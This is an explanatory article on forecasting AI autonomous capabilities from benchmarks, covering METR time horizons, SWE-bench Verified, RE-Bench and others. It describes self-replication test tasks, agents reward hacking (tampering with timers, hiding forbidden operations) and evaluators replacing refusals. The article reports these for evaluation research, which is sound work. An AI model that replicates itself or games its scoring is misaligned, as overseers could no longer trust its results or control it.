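# Benchmark-based forecasts of when AI systems reach autonomous capabilities

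## What a benchmark-based capability forecast consists of

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, with a fixed set of problems and a fixed way of marking the answers. In a benchmark-based capability forecast, the forecaster gives probabilities for how high the best system will score by some date, or for when a system will first reach some score. These forecasts often concern autonomous capabilities. A system is autonomous in this sense if it can finish a task of many steps without human help, whether or not it has aims of its own.

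AI developers have a practical use for these forecasts because many of them have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities (Kwa, West et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). Developers that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, also commit to estimating when their models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far, and they notify the EU's AI Office of the framework containing the estimate. Researchers often forecast to test how well they understand AI progress.

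### Agents and their tests

A language model on its own only produces text. Engineers make it act by adding a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. The model and scaffold together form an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from the testing organisation METR, describes how this works. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model replies with a next action, perhaps after some reasoning. If the action is a command for a Linux machine, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the model's input, and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the agent returns an answer or reaches a limit.

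Scaffolds differ a lot in quality. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a simple one with a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a cap of 50 messages. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Because a score depends on both the model and its scaffold, a forecast of "the model's score" is incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold.

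SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repair tasks from Python projects on GitHub. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of a forecasting survey, covers three more agent benchmarks. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research with seven open-ended problems, such as training the old language model GPT-2 further for a new purpose. Cybench takes its tasks from professional hacking contests. OSWorld tests how well AI systems do simple chores on an ordinary computer, such as adding page numbers to a document.

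Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know how close AI agents were to sustaining themselves by making money, buying computing power with it, installing copies of themselves on new machines, and dropping strategies that fail. Multiple-choice tests and programming puzzles give little information about this danger, which depends on what a system does in real surroundings. Self-copying also complicates other risk estimates, because it is much harder to set an upper limit on what a system might do if thousands or millions of copies could run for years.

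### From task suite to marking

Benchmark-based forecasting has six parts, in this order: a task suite, a score, a question, a forecast, a resolution and a mark for the forecast. An invented benchmark, Errand-100, can illustrate all six.

Errand-100 has a task suite of 100 computer tasks, from renaming a folder of files to repairing a broken web shop. Each task comes with a simulated computer and a small program that checks the result. In January 2027 the best agent completes 40 of the tasks, so its score is 40%.

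Some real benchmarks use scales other than percentages. On RE-Bench, the starting code given to every agent scores 0, the level of human experts is 1, and an agent can score above 1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running page of results, gives each agent a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate.

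Next someone writes a question with a deadline, such as "What will be the highest score on Errand-100 by 31 December 2027?" The accompanying rules specify which leaderboard counts and whether an agent may, for example, try each task five times and submit its best attempt. A real example, from AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), is "What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?"

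A forecaster, Ana, thinks the final score is as likely to fall below 70% as above it, so her median is 70%. She sees a 20% chance of a score under 60% and a 20% chance of a score over 80%, so those values are her 20th and 80th percentiles. The 20th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 20% chance of falling below, and the median is the 50th percentile. The range from 60% to 80% is Ana's 60% credible interval, which means she believes there is a 60% probability that it contains the true value.

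Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a real forecast in the same terms. In January 2026 she expected the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate to be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. The interval extends about 16 hours above her estimate and 9 hours below it, but the ratios are close, at about 1.7 and 1.6, which suits a quantity that grows by doubling.

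Organisers who survey many forecasters need one figure for the group. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the announcement of a yearly survey, uses the median of the forecasters' medians, so that a few extreme answers have little effect. Some organisers report separate figures for experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments).

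On 31 December 2027, the top score on the Errand-100 leaderboard is 78%. In the resolution step, the organiser settles the question at that score, regardless of how useful people think the winning agent is.

The last step is to grade the forecast. If the organiser also asked for the chance that the score would reach 80%, Ana's distribution would give 20%, while her rival Ben said 60%. One common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score stayed below 80%, so Ana's penalty is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, and Ben's is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. Ana did better, but a single question proves little about either forecaster. Events to which she gives 20% ought to happen about one time in five, and checking this takes many questions.

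People who took the AI Digest survey for 2025 forecast scores on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI gives a starting score of 55% (71.7% for people who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model), a median forecast of 88%, and an actual result of 80.9%.

### A score by a date, or a date for a score

Ana's question fixed the date and left the score open. The organiser could equally have fixed the score and asked when an agent would first reach 80%. Both answers can come from one set of beliefs, because the best score on record never goes down so long as the test and its rules stay the same. "The record stands at 80% or more at the end of 2028" and "the record first reached 80% by the end of 2028" describe the same event. In symbols, write S(t) for the record at date t and T(s) for the first date on which the record reaches s. Then

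P(T(s) ≤ t) = P(S(t) ≥ s).

Suppose Ana fills in her beliefs for three successive years:

| Chance that the record has reached | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| 70% | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 5% | 22% | 45% |

Each column is a forecast of the score on a given date, and the first column contains the figures she gave earlier. Each row is a forecast of the date for a given score. Her median date for 80% is the end of 2028, and her median date for 90% is after the end of 2029. Working out these dates required her forecasts for the later years as well as the first column.

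Pimpale and colleagues produced both forms of forecast from one statistical model. For agents with the best public scaffolds, they forecast a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. They expected the score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They calculated the interval by fitting their curves 10,000 times to resampled data and recording when each curve reached 90%.

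The interval allows for an arrival five months early or eighteen months late. It extends further on the late side partly because the model's S-shaped curve flattens towards 100%, so a small shortfall in score near the top means a long delay. A date can be uncertain even when the central estimate looks precise. The central estimate for agents matching the experts on RE-Bench was around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

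People's answers to the two forms can be hard to reconcile, unlike those from a fitted curve. In April and May 2026, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) answered both forms about time horizons at an 80% success rate. The record was then 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
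|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups differ by half an hour on the first question and by nine years on the second. The experts' two medians are also hard to reconcile with a steady trend. They expected the increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, a factor of about 2.3, to take about eight months, but the increase from 3.4 to 8 hours, a factor of about 2.4, to take until 2030. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or the form of the question may have caused the mismatch, an effect that surveyors of AI researchers have found repeatedly.

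*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives a further reason, taken from research on forecasting, to ask for a whole distribution over dates. If an event happens a week after its deadline, everyone who gave it a high probability of happening in time scores badly, although most people would call those forecasts nearly right. A distribution also includes the probabilities for other dates, which a forecast for a single deadline leaves out.

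### From human-level AI to benchmark scores

For decades, forecasters mostly asked when machines would match people in general ability. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) traces the practice to 1972, when Donald Michie polled participants in a London lecture series. Most of them thought machines would take 50 years or more to reach that level. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 such surveys by the time they published their own.

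The best-known series of surveys was sent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 to researchers who had published at the main machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, compared with a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey.

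These surveys collected probabilities, and their organisers fitted a full curve to each person's answers. But the forecasts could not be resolved, because nobody can check "every task" and the definition changed from survey to survey. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked most respondents about machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conceded that their own term, "transformative AI", was ambiguous enough to make forecasting difficult, and asked about percentages of paid human tasks instead.

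Even the narrower items could be hard to settle. Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, and they counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to, so a forecast may concern work that no laboratory has attempted. They also kept every task from the 2016 list without removing those that AI systems had already achieved.

Long horizons add to the problem, because a forecaster who names 2047 will get very little feedback on that forecast for two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute still asks about artificial general intelligence, but it settles the question by vote, counting the event as having occurred when more than half of its own panel agrees that such a system exists. The experts' median year for the event, if it happens this century, is 2050.

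Benchmark questions avoid most of these problems. They resolve within a few years under rules published beforehand, so forecasters can compare their errors and try again. Pimpale and colleagues looked for benchmarks that were hard to solve but easy to check, tested economically valuable skills, and were already used by others, so that results would be comparable.

A benchmark-based forecast predicts something narrower than the capability the benchmark is meant to track. RE-Bench was meant to track the automation of AI research, but Epoch AI warns that its tasks are "clean", with good feedback and little going on in parallel, and that a high score would not mean that AI research can be automated. Two people can therefore agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores imply. Someone who thinks human-level AI is decades away may expect benchmark progress to be slow, or may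 expect it to be fast but think that it matters less. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away.

Benchmarks also saturate, which means that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. If three agents complete 97, 98 and 99 of the tasks in Errand-100, their order may depend on luck or a couple of faulty tasks. Kwa and colleagues observe that individual benchmarks are saturating faster and faster.

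In May 2026 METR added a notice that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon and attributes its width to a nearly saturated test. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

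Long-range forecasts face a more basic problem. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can predict benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2035, because nobody has yet built a benchmark hard enough to challenge them. Kwa and his co-authors designed the time horizon partly to address this problem, by placing easy and hard tests on a single scale based on how long they take humans to complete.

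## How tests of autonomous AI behaviour are built

Time horizons, like other scores, depend on the tasks used to measure them. To build a test of autonomous behaviour, researchers choose the abilities they want to measure, write self-contained tasks, build a computer environment for each one, and write a program that scores the result. They usually time skilled people on the same tasks. Then they fit the model with a scaffold, run it on every task several times, and check the runs for cheating. A decision at any of these steps can change the score, and a forecaster who doesn't know about it may wrongly conclude that AI capabilities have changed.

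### Choosing what to test

SWE-bench Verified tests only bug fixing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent gets the text of a problem report and a copy of the project's code, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. The reports come from 12 projects whose developers had already fixed each problem. OpenAI's annotators estimated that 196 of the 500 problems would take a developer under 15 minutes to fix and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

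HCAST, a broader suite from METR, has tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, all of which an agent can do by typing text commands. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of these tasks, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A typical eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics chip.

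*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests hacking with 40 tasks taken from four professional-level "capture the flag" contests. The agent has to find a weakness in a program or server and exploit it to get a secret string, the flag. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks written for agents that use a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does, in programs such as Chrome and the LibreOffice spreadsheet. About a quarter of these tasks involve more than one program. Thirty of the 369 are impossible, for example because they rely on a feature that no longer exists, and the agent passes these by declaring that the task can't be done.

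How builders select tasks affects both the level of scores and their trend over time. Some builders keep only tasks that current models fail, and Kwa and colleagues object that this biases the comparison with people. It can also mislead forecasters, because scores start near zero by design and part of the later rise may only offset that selection. HCAST's builders looked for realistic tasks that require economically useful skills, whether or not the tasks are hard for AI systems. To measure older models, METR also added 66 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds each, written by people who had not seen any model's results on them.

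Letting an agent try to spread across the internet would be dangerous, so suites for autonomous replication test parts of the process instead. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at METR (then called ARC Evals) did this with 12 tasks. These included finding a password in a file system, setting up an open-source language model on a rented server, writing a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine restarts, and stealing a consenting student's login details with a phishing email. All 12 were easier than replication in the wild, so an agent that could replicate would probably solve most or all of them. Failure is therefore evidence that the tested agent can't replicate, although an agent that passes may still be unable to.

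Kinniment and colleagues also gave the agents ready-made accounts for most tasks. Otherwise one weakness, such as failing to sign up for an email service, could have made the agents fail many tasks at once. A single improvement could then have raised results on all of those tasks together, and such sudden jumps in a score are hard to forecast.

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which breaks self-replication into component skills and tests them separately. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts its autonomy tasks into simplified self-replication, simplified AI research, and "precursors", the skills that come before a hazardous capability. *SOCK* (2025) uses five tasks to grade models on two scales, replication and persistence.

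### Writing a task and building its environment

An HCAST task consists of instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a scoring program. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. They must give a competent outsider enough information to do the task, since neither the agents nor the people METR times know the project's history. A long task must also be a single piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a team could split them up. Debugging a complex system may take many hours, and a team could not divide the work because each repair exposes the next problem.

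Every attempt needs a fresh computer, so Xie and colleagues ran OSWorld's tasks on virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a real one. The agent can't damage the real machine, and the software can restore the simulated one to a saved state before the next attempt. Many OSWorld tasks start with files already open and windows arranged, because people often want help in the middle of their work.

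In Cybench, agents get a Linux machine with hacking tools and, for some tasks, a separate server to attack. In one task, the agent's copy of the target program contains a dummy flag, and only the copy on the server has the real one, so the agent can study the code but has to attack the server to score.

Kinniment and colleagues let their agents act on the real internet, so a person had to watch. In the phishing task, the overseer intercepted the agent's emails and wrote the student's replies. This oversight is laborious and hard to repeat exactly. METR's later suites do without it. A program scores every task, no task involves interacting with other agents, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

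Builders also have to show that a task is possible. METR had a person complete each task at least once. Zhang, Perry and colleagues wrote a solution script for each Cybench task and ran it automatically. For OSWorld, two team members who had not written a task tried to do it and reported unclear instructions, crashes and scoring errors.

### Scoring the result

A scoring program usually inspects the state that the agent leaves behind, so it can accept any route to the right result. OSWorld uses 134 checking functions, one of which reads the browser's data to see whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies. SWE-bench Verified uses two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct repair. The second passes before the repair and should still pass afterwards, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

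The programs that grade these tasks can be wrong. One task in the original SWE-bench was to fix a setting that the software ignored, but a solution could pass the hidden tests only if it produced a warning message whose exact wording was not in the problem report. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, discarded 68.3% of them, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

Many faults remained after the screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve reliably. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the suite). An agent that solved every task except the faulty ones would score about 84%, below the 88% that the median forecaster in the AI Digest survey expected by the end of 2025.

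Most of these suites score each attempt as a pass or a fail. These scores are easy to interpret, but they don't distinguish an agent that nearly succeeds from one that makes no progress, so they may give little warning before success rates rise.

Giving agents credit for milestones provides more warning. Zhang, Perry and colleagues split Cybench tasks into questions that lead up to the flag. In one task the agent has to name the file with the login details, the file with the security flaw, the faulty operator in the code, and the type of value that would exploit it, and then report the flag. In a test run GPT-4o missed the second question and got the other four right, for a milestone score of 0.8. But each question also hints at what to look for, so the researchers also test agents without the questions.

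Scores on long tasks can differ greatly depending on whether agents get partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best agent had fully completed 20.6% of them but scored 54.8% with partial credit. A forecast of "the score on OSWorld 2.0" could refer to either figure.

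RE-Bench uses continuous scores because its seven machine-learning tasks have no natural finishing point. An agent can always make a program a little faster or a model a little more accurate.

| RE-Bench task | What the agent must do | Raw result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that gives a model further training, without changing its behaviour | Logarithm of the running time |
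| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast graphics-chip code for a running total | Logarithm of the running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model after someone has scrambled its table of word codes | Error in predicting web text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one | Error of a model with those settings, plus the error of the prediction |
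| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-predicting model without common operations such as division | Error in predicting web text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2 into a good chatbot | Share of comparisons won, with another model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Build a scaffold with which GPT-3.5 can solve contest problems in the Rust language | Share of 175 problems solved |

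Seconds and percentages don't average sensibly, so RE-Bench converts every result to its common scale by comparing it with the starting code and an expert's reference solution:

normalised score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

In a hypothetical task, a script takes 240 seconds at the start and the expert's version takes 60. The raw result is the logarithm of the time, so each halving counts equally. The expert halved the time twice, which earns a score of 1. An agent that cuts the time to 120 seconds has halved it once and scores 0.5, and an agent that reaches 30 seconds has halved it three times and scores 1.5.

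METR converts these scores back into passes and fails when it calculates time horizons. An agent passes a RE-Bench task if it matches the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised the score needed to pass.

### Timing people

METR pays professionals to do its tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they work in the same environment as the agents while METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST tasks, they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

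Kwa and colleagues had data on 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. Leaving out the failures can make hard tasks look shorter than they are, but many people seem to have failed for reasons that don't apply to an agent. Some lacked the expertise, and the pay scheme gave people a reason to quit early and move on to a task they had a better chance of completing. Short tasks have a different problem, because recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes show that people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

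If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length. A 2026 analysis by METR found that 80% of individual timings were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily be a three-hour task.

Other builders collect human baselines more cheaply. Cybench uses the time the first team took to solve each task in the original contest, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. These times aren't comparable with METR's averages because they come only from the fastest team. For OSWorld, Xie and colleagues gave the tasks to computer science students who had not used the programs before. The students took a median of 112 seconds per task and got about 72% right, which is the score that "human level" on OSWorld refers to.

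### Running the agents

Scores depend heavily on the scaffold, so researchers begin with capability elicitation, in which they try different scaffolds and instructions to get the best performance from the model. They do this on a separate development set, because tuning an agent on the test tasks would fit it to those tasks and inflate the score.

METR chooses among several scaffolds, including commercial ones such as Claude Code and Codex. One of its own, Triframe, has the model write a plan and then propose six commands, three based on the plan and three without using it. The model rates each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average rating.

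METR's 2024 guidance also covers failures during the final test. If a failure has an easy fix and doesn't reflect a real limit of the model, the evaluators should correct it or count the run as a success. If there is no obvious fix, the failure stands. Telling these cases apart takes judgement, and METR warns that excusing a real failure overstates the model's ability, while missing an easy fix understates it. An experienced small team might need up to a month for the work.

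A model may also refuse a task it could do. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability, so their overseers replaced refusals with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue.

Changes to the set-up make scores from different dates harder to compare. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks and notes a major upgrade to the scaffold in February 2026. METR moved its tests to Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, in January 2026. When METR ran five models on the same tasks under both systems, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old one. All the new time horizons were still within the earlier uncertainty ranges.

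An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR runs each agent six times per task. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. With only one run per task, whether it passed the tasks in that last group would have depended on luck.

METR then checks the runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. An agent might, for example, tamper with the clock that times its program. METR searches the records of the runs for keywords, has language models read them, and reads some by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. METR also checks whether the agent ran out of its allowance of text before it could finish. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but with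 repairs and reviews an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

Automatic checks miss some cheating. In RE-Bench's restricted-architecture task, models sometimes use the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the software can't detect. Kwa and colleagues judged that this didn't meaningfully affect their results.

### Why long tasks are scarce

As agents improved, METR needed more hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks from HCAST and removed 15, which brought the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also revised 53 tasks. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or openings for reward hacking. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

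The larger suite gave more precise results. The upper limit of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates also changed, mostly because of the new tasks and chance variation between runs. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

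Cost is the main reason long tasks are scarce. Even short tasks take a lot of work to build. Nine students spent about 1,800 hours building OSWorld, or nearly five hours per task, although a person finishes the typical task in under two minutes. An eight-hour task needs more material and more checking, and each timed attempt can take a specialist's whole working day. People also fail more than half of their attempts at many of METR's longer tasks. At a 50% success rate, a builder who wants three successful timed attempts at an eight-hour task should expect to pay for six, or up to 48 hours of work.

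Test suites have few very difficult tasks, and agents soon solve most of a suite. The best agent in the original OSWorld study scored 12.24%. By July 2026, the leading agents scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version. In METR's January 2026 suite, no task is longer than 30 hours, so once an agent passes most of the long tasks, its measured time horizon depends on the few it still fails. Harder replacements such as OSWorld 2.0 leave more room for improvement, but forecasters have almost no past results on them to work from.

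### Public tasks, private tasks and contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the tasks or solutions of a test. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because all its tasks and their original fixes are on GitHub. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that wasn't specified in the problem report. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes.

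OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and in February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it.

One way to keep test tasks out of a model's training data is to use new tasks. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks were newer than the training data of all but one of the models in the original study. This protection weakens as developers train models on later data. Keeping tasks private protects them for longer, and METR does this for about 85% of its January 2026 suite. The public tasks are 28 of the 157 from HCAST, one of the 66 very short tasks, and all five from RE-Bench.

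Keeping test tasks private doesn't stop a laboratory from training its models on similar work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that HCAST's published descriptions reveal the topic of each task. In 2025 the best agents had time horizons between one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Many HCAST tasks of about that length are hacking contests or machine-learning problems. A laboratory could buy or generate training material on those topics, and passing one or two more tasks would raise its model's time horizon significantly. Developers could also cause this unintentionally, because they have their own reasons to improve these skills. In a reply, one of the METR paper's authors disagreed with parts of the argument but ranked the limited number and range of tasks among the main reasons people misread time horizons.

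METR recalculated its results using only the private tasks to check whether the public ones had affected them. For most models, the 50% time horizon changed by no more than 5% to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, the previous model, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

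METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can move the result. Training on the public tasks could also produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. The model also does particularly well on other tasks that involve optimising a program.

That reading is plausible, because leaving out the public tasks also removes five of the suite's 31 long ones, which would lower the estimate for any agent that was good at them. The comparison can't rule out the broader worry, though, because if a laboratory trained on material resembling the whole suite, its models' scores on private tasks would rise too, and the two estimates could still agree. Both 12 hours and 7 hours lie inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra reported for this model, so the uncertainty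 from having so few long tasks is much larger than the gap between the two estimates.

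## How pass rates become a time horizon

METR runs an agent on every task in its suite and records whether it passes or fails each one. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. Because it is defined by task length, the time horizon depends less on the mix of tasks than the overall pass rate, which is higher when the suite contains more easy tasks.

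### The formula

Let t be the time a skilled person takes to do a task. METR gives each agent two numbers, h and β, and calculates the agent's probability of success p as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ(x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number x into a probability. It equals 0.5 when x is 0, approaches 1 as x grows, and approaches 0 as x becomes very negative.

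The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For the logistic function, p / (1 − p) equals e^x. With natural logarithms this gives

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

If a task takes people exactly h, the agent's odds of success are 1 to 1, or a 50% chance, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds.

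Solving the same equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80%, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.8. Then 1/β is 1.25, and one quarter to the power of 1.25 is about 0.177. Multiplying by 120 gives an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes. The whole curve for this agent looks like this:

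| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 46 to 1 | 98% |
| 21 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1.7 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 0.57 to 1 | 36% |
| 8 hours | 0.33 to 1 | 25% |

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope. Another agent with the same 50% horizon of 120 minutes but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about 38 minutes, so it would be much more reliable on short tasks. Slopes can be shallow in practice. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, compared with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6.

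Many users would want far more than 80% reliability. For the agent in the table, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 23 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Fitting the curve

METR finds h and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the observed results most probable. For each task, let S be the share of attempts that the agent passed, and let p be the chance of success on a trial curve. The best h and β are those that maximise

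Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)],

where the sum runs over all tasks and w is a weight for each task. The expression in brackets is highest when p equals S. Suppose an agent passes a task in three attempts out of four. The expression is −0.56 if the curve gives a 75% chance, −0.69 if it gives 50%, and −0.79 if it gives 95%. No single curve can match every task, so the fit is a compromise. METR fits each agent separately, and one agent's results have no effect on another's horizon.

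The weights prevent groups of similar tasks from dominating the result. The suite has about 80 task families of 1 to 20 tasks each, and each task's weight w is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of one quarter, so the family counts four times as much as a family with only one task. With equal weights it would count 16 times as much, although 16 variations on a problem give less information about an agent than 16 unrelated problems.

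METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates rerunning the evaluation on a fresh set of tasks. A program draws task families at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as before. It then draws tasks from each chosen family and attempts from each chosen task in the same way, recalculates the weights, and fits a new curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the 95% confidence interval. The program draws families first because an agent that fails one task in a family will often fail the others. Drawing tasks one by one would treat those failures as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

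For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours extends a factor of 2.3 below the central estimate and a factor of 5.5 above it. It is lopsided because the agent's curve reaches 50% near the long end of the suite, where few tasks constrain it. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks with estimated lengths over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. If a bootstrap draw leaves out several of the tasks Opus 4.6 failed, the curve may not fall to 50% until well beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task.

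### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they have less to look up. An agent that runs all night may still have a horizon of a few minutes if it can't solve anything harder.

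The figure also doesn't apply to all two-hour work, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so an agent could have a horizon of hours in one field and seconds in another.

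Even within software, METR likens the people it times to new hires or freelancers, and thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would take in their normal job. A programmer who knows a codebase well may finish a "two-hour" task much faster. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do a professional's day of work, which also involves other people and goals that no program can score.

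An agent with a two-hour horizon usually either can or can't do a given two-hour task, rather than having an even chance at each one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared METR's fitted curves with the results of repeated attempts. If the attempts were independent, the curves would imply that about 60% of agent-task pairs had only passes or only failures. The real share was 83%. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than the number of runs suggests, and a more precise horizon estimate requires more tasks.

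### Sources of error

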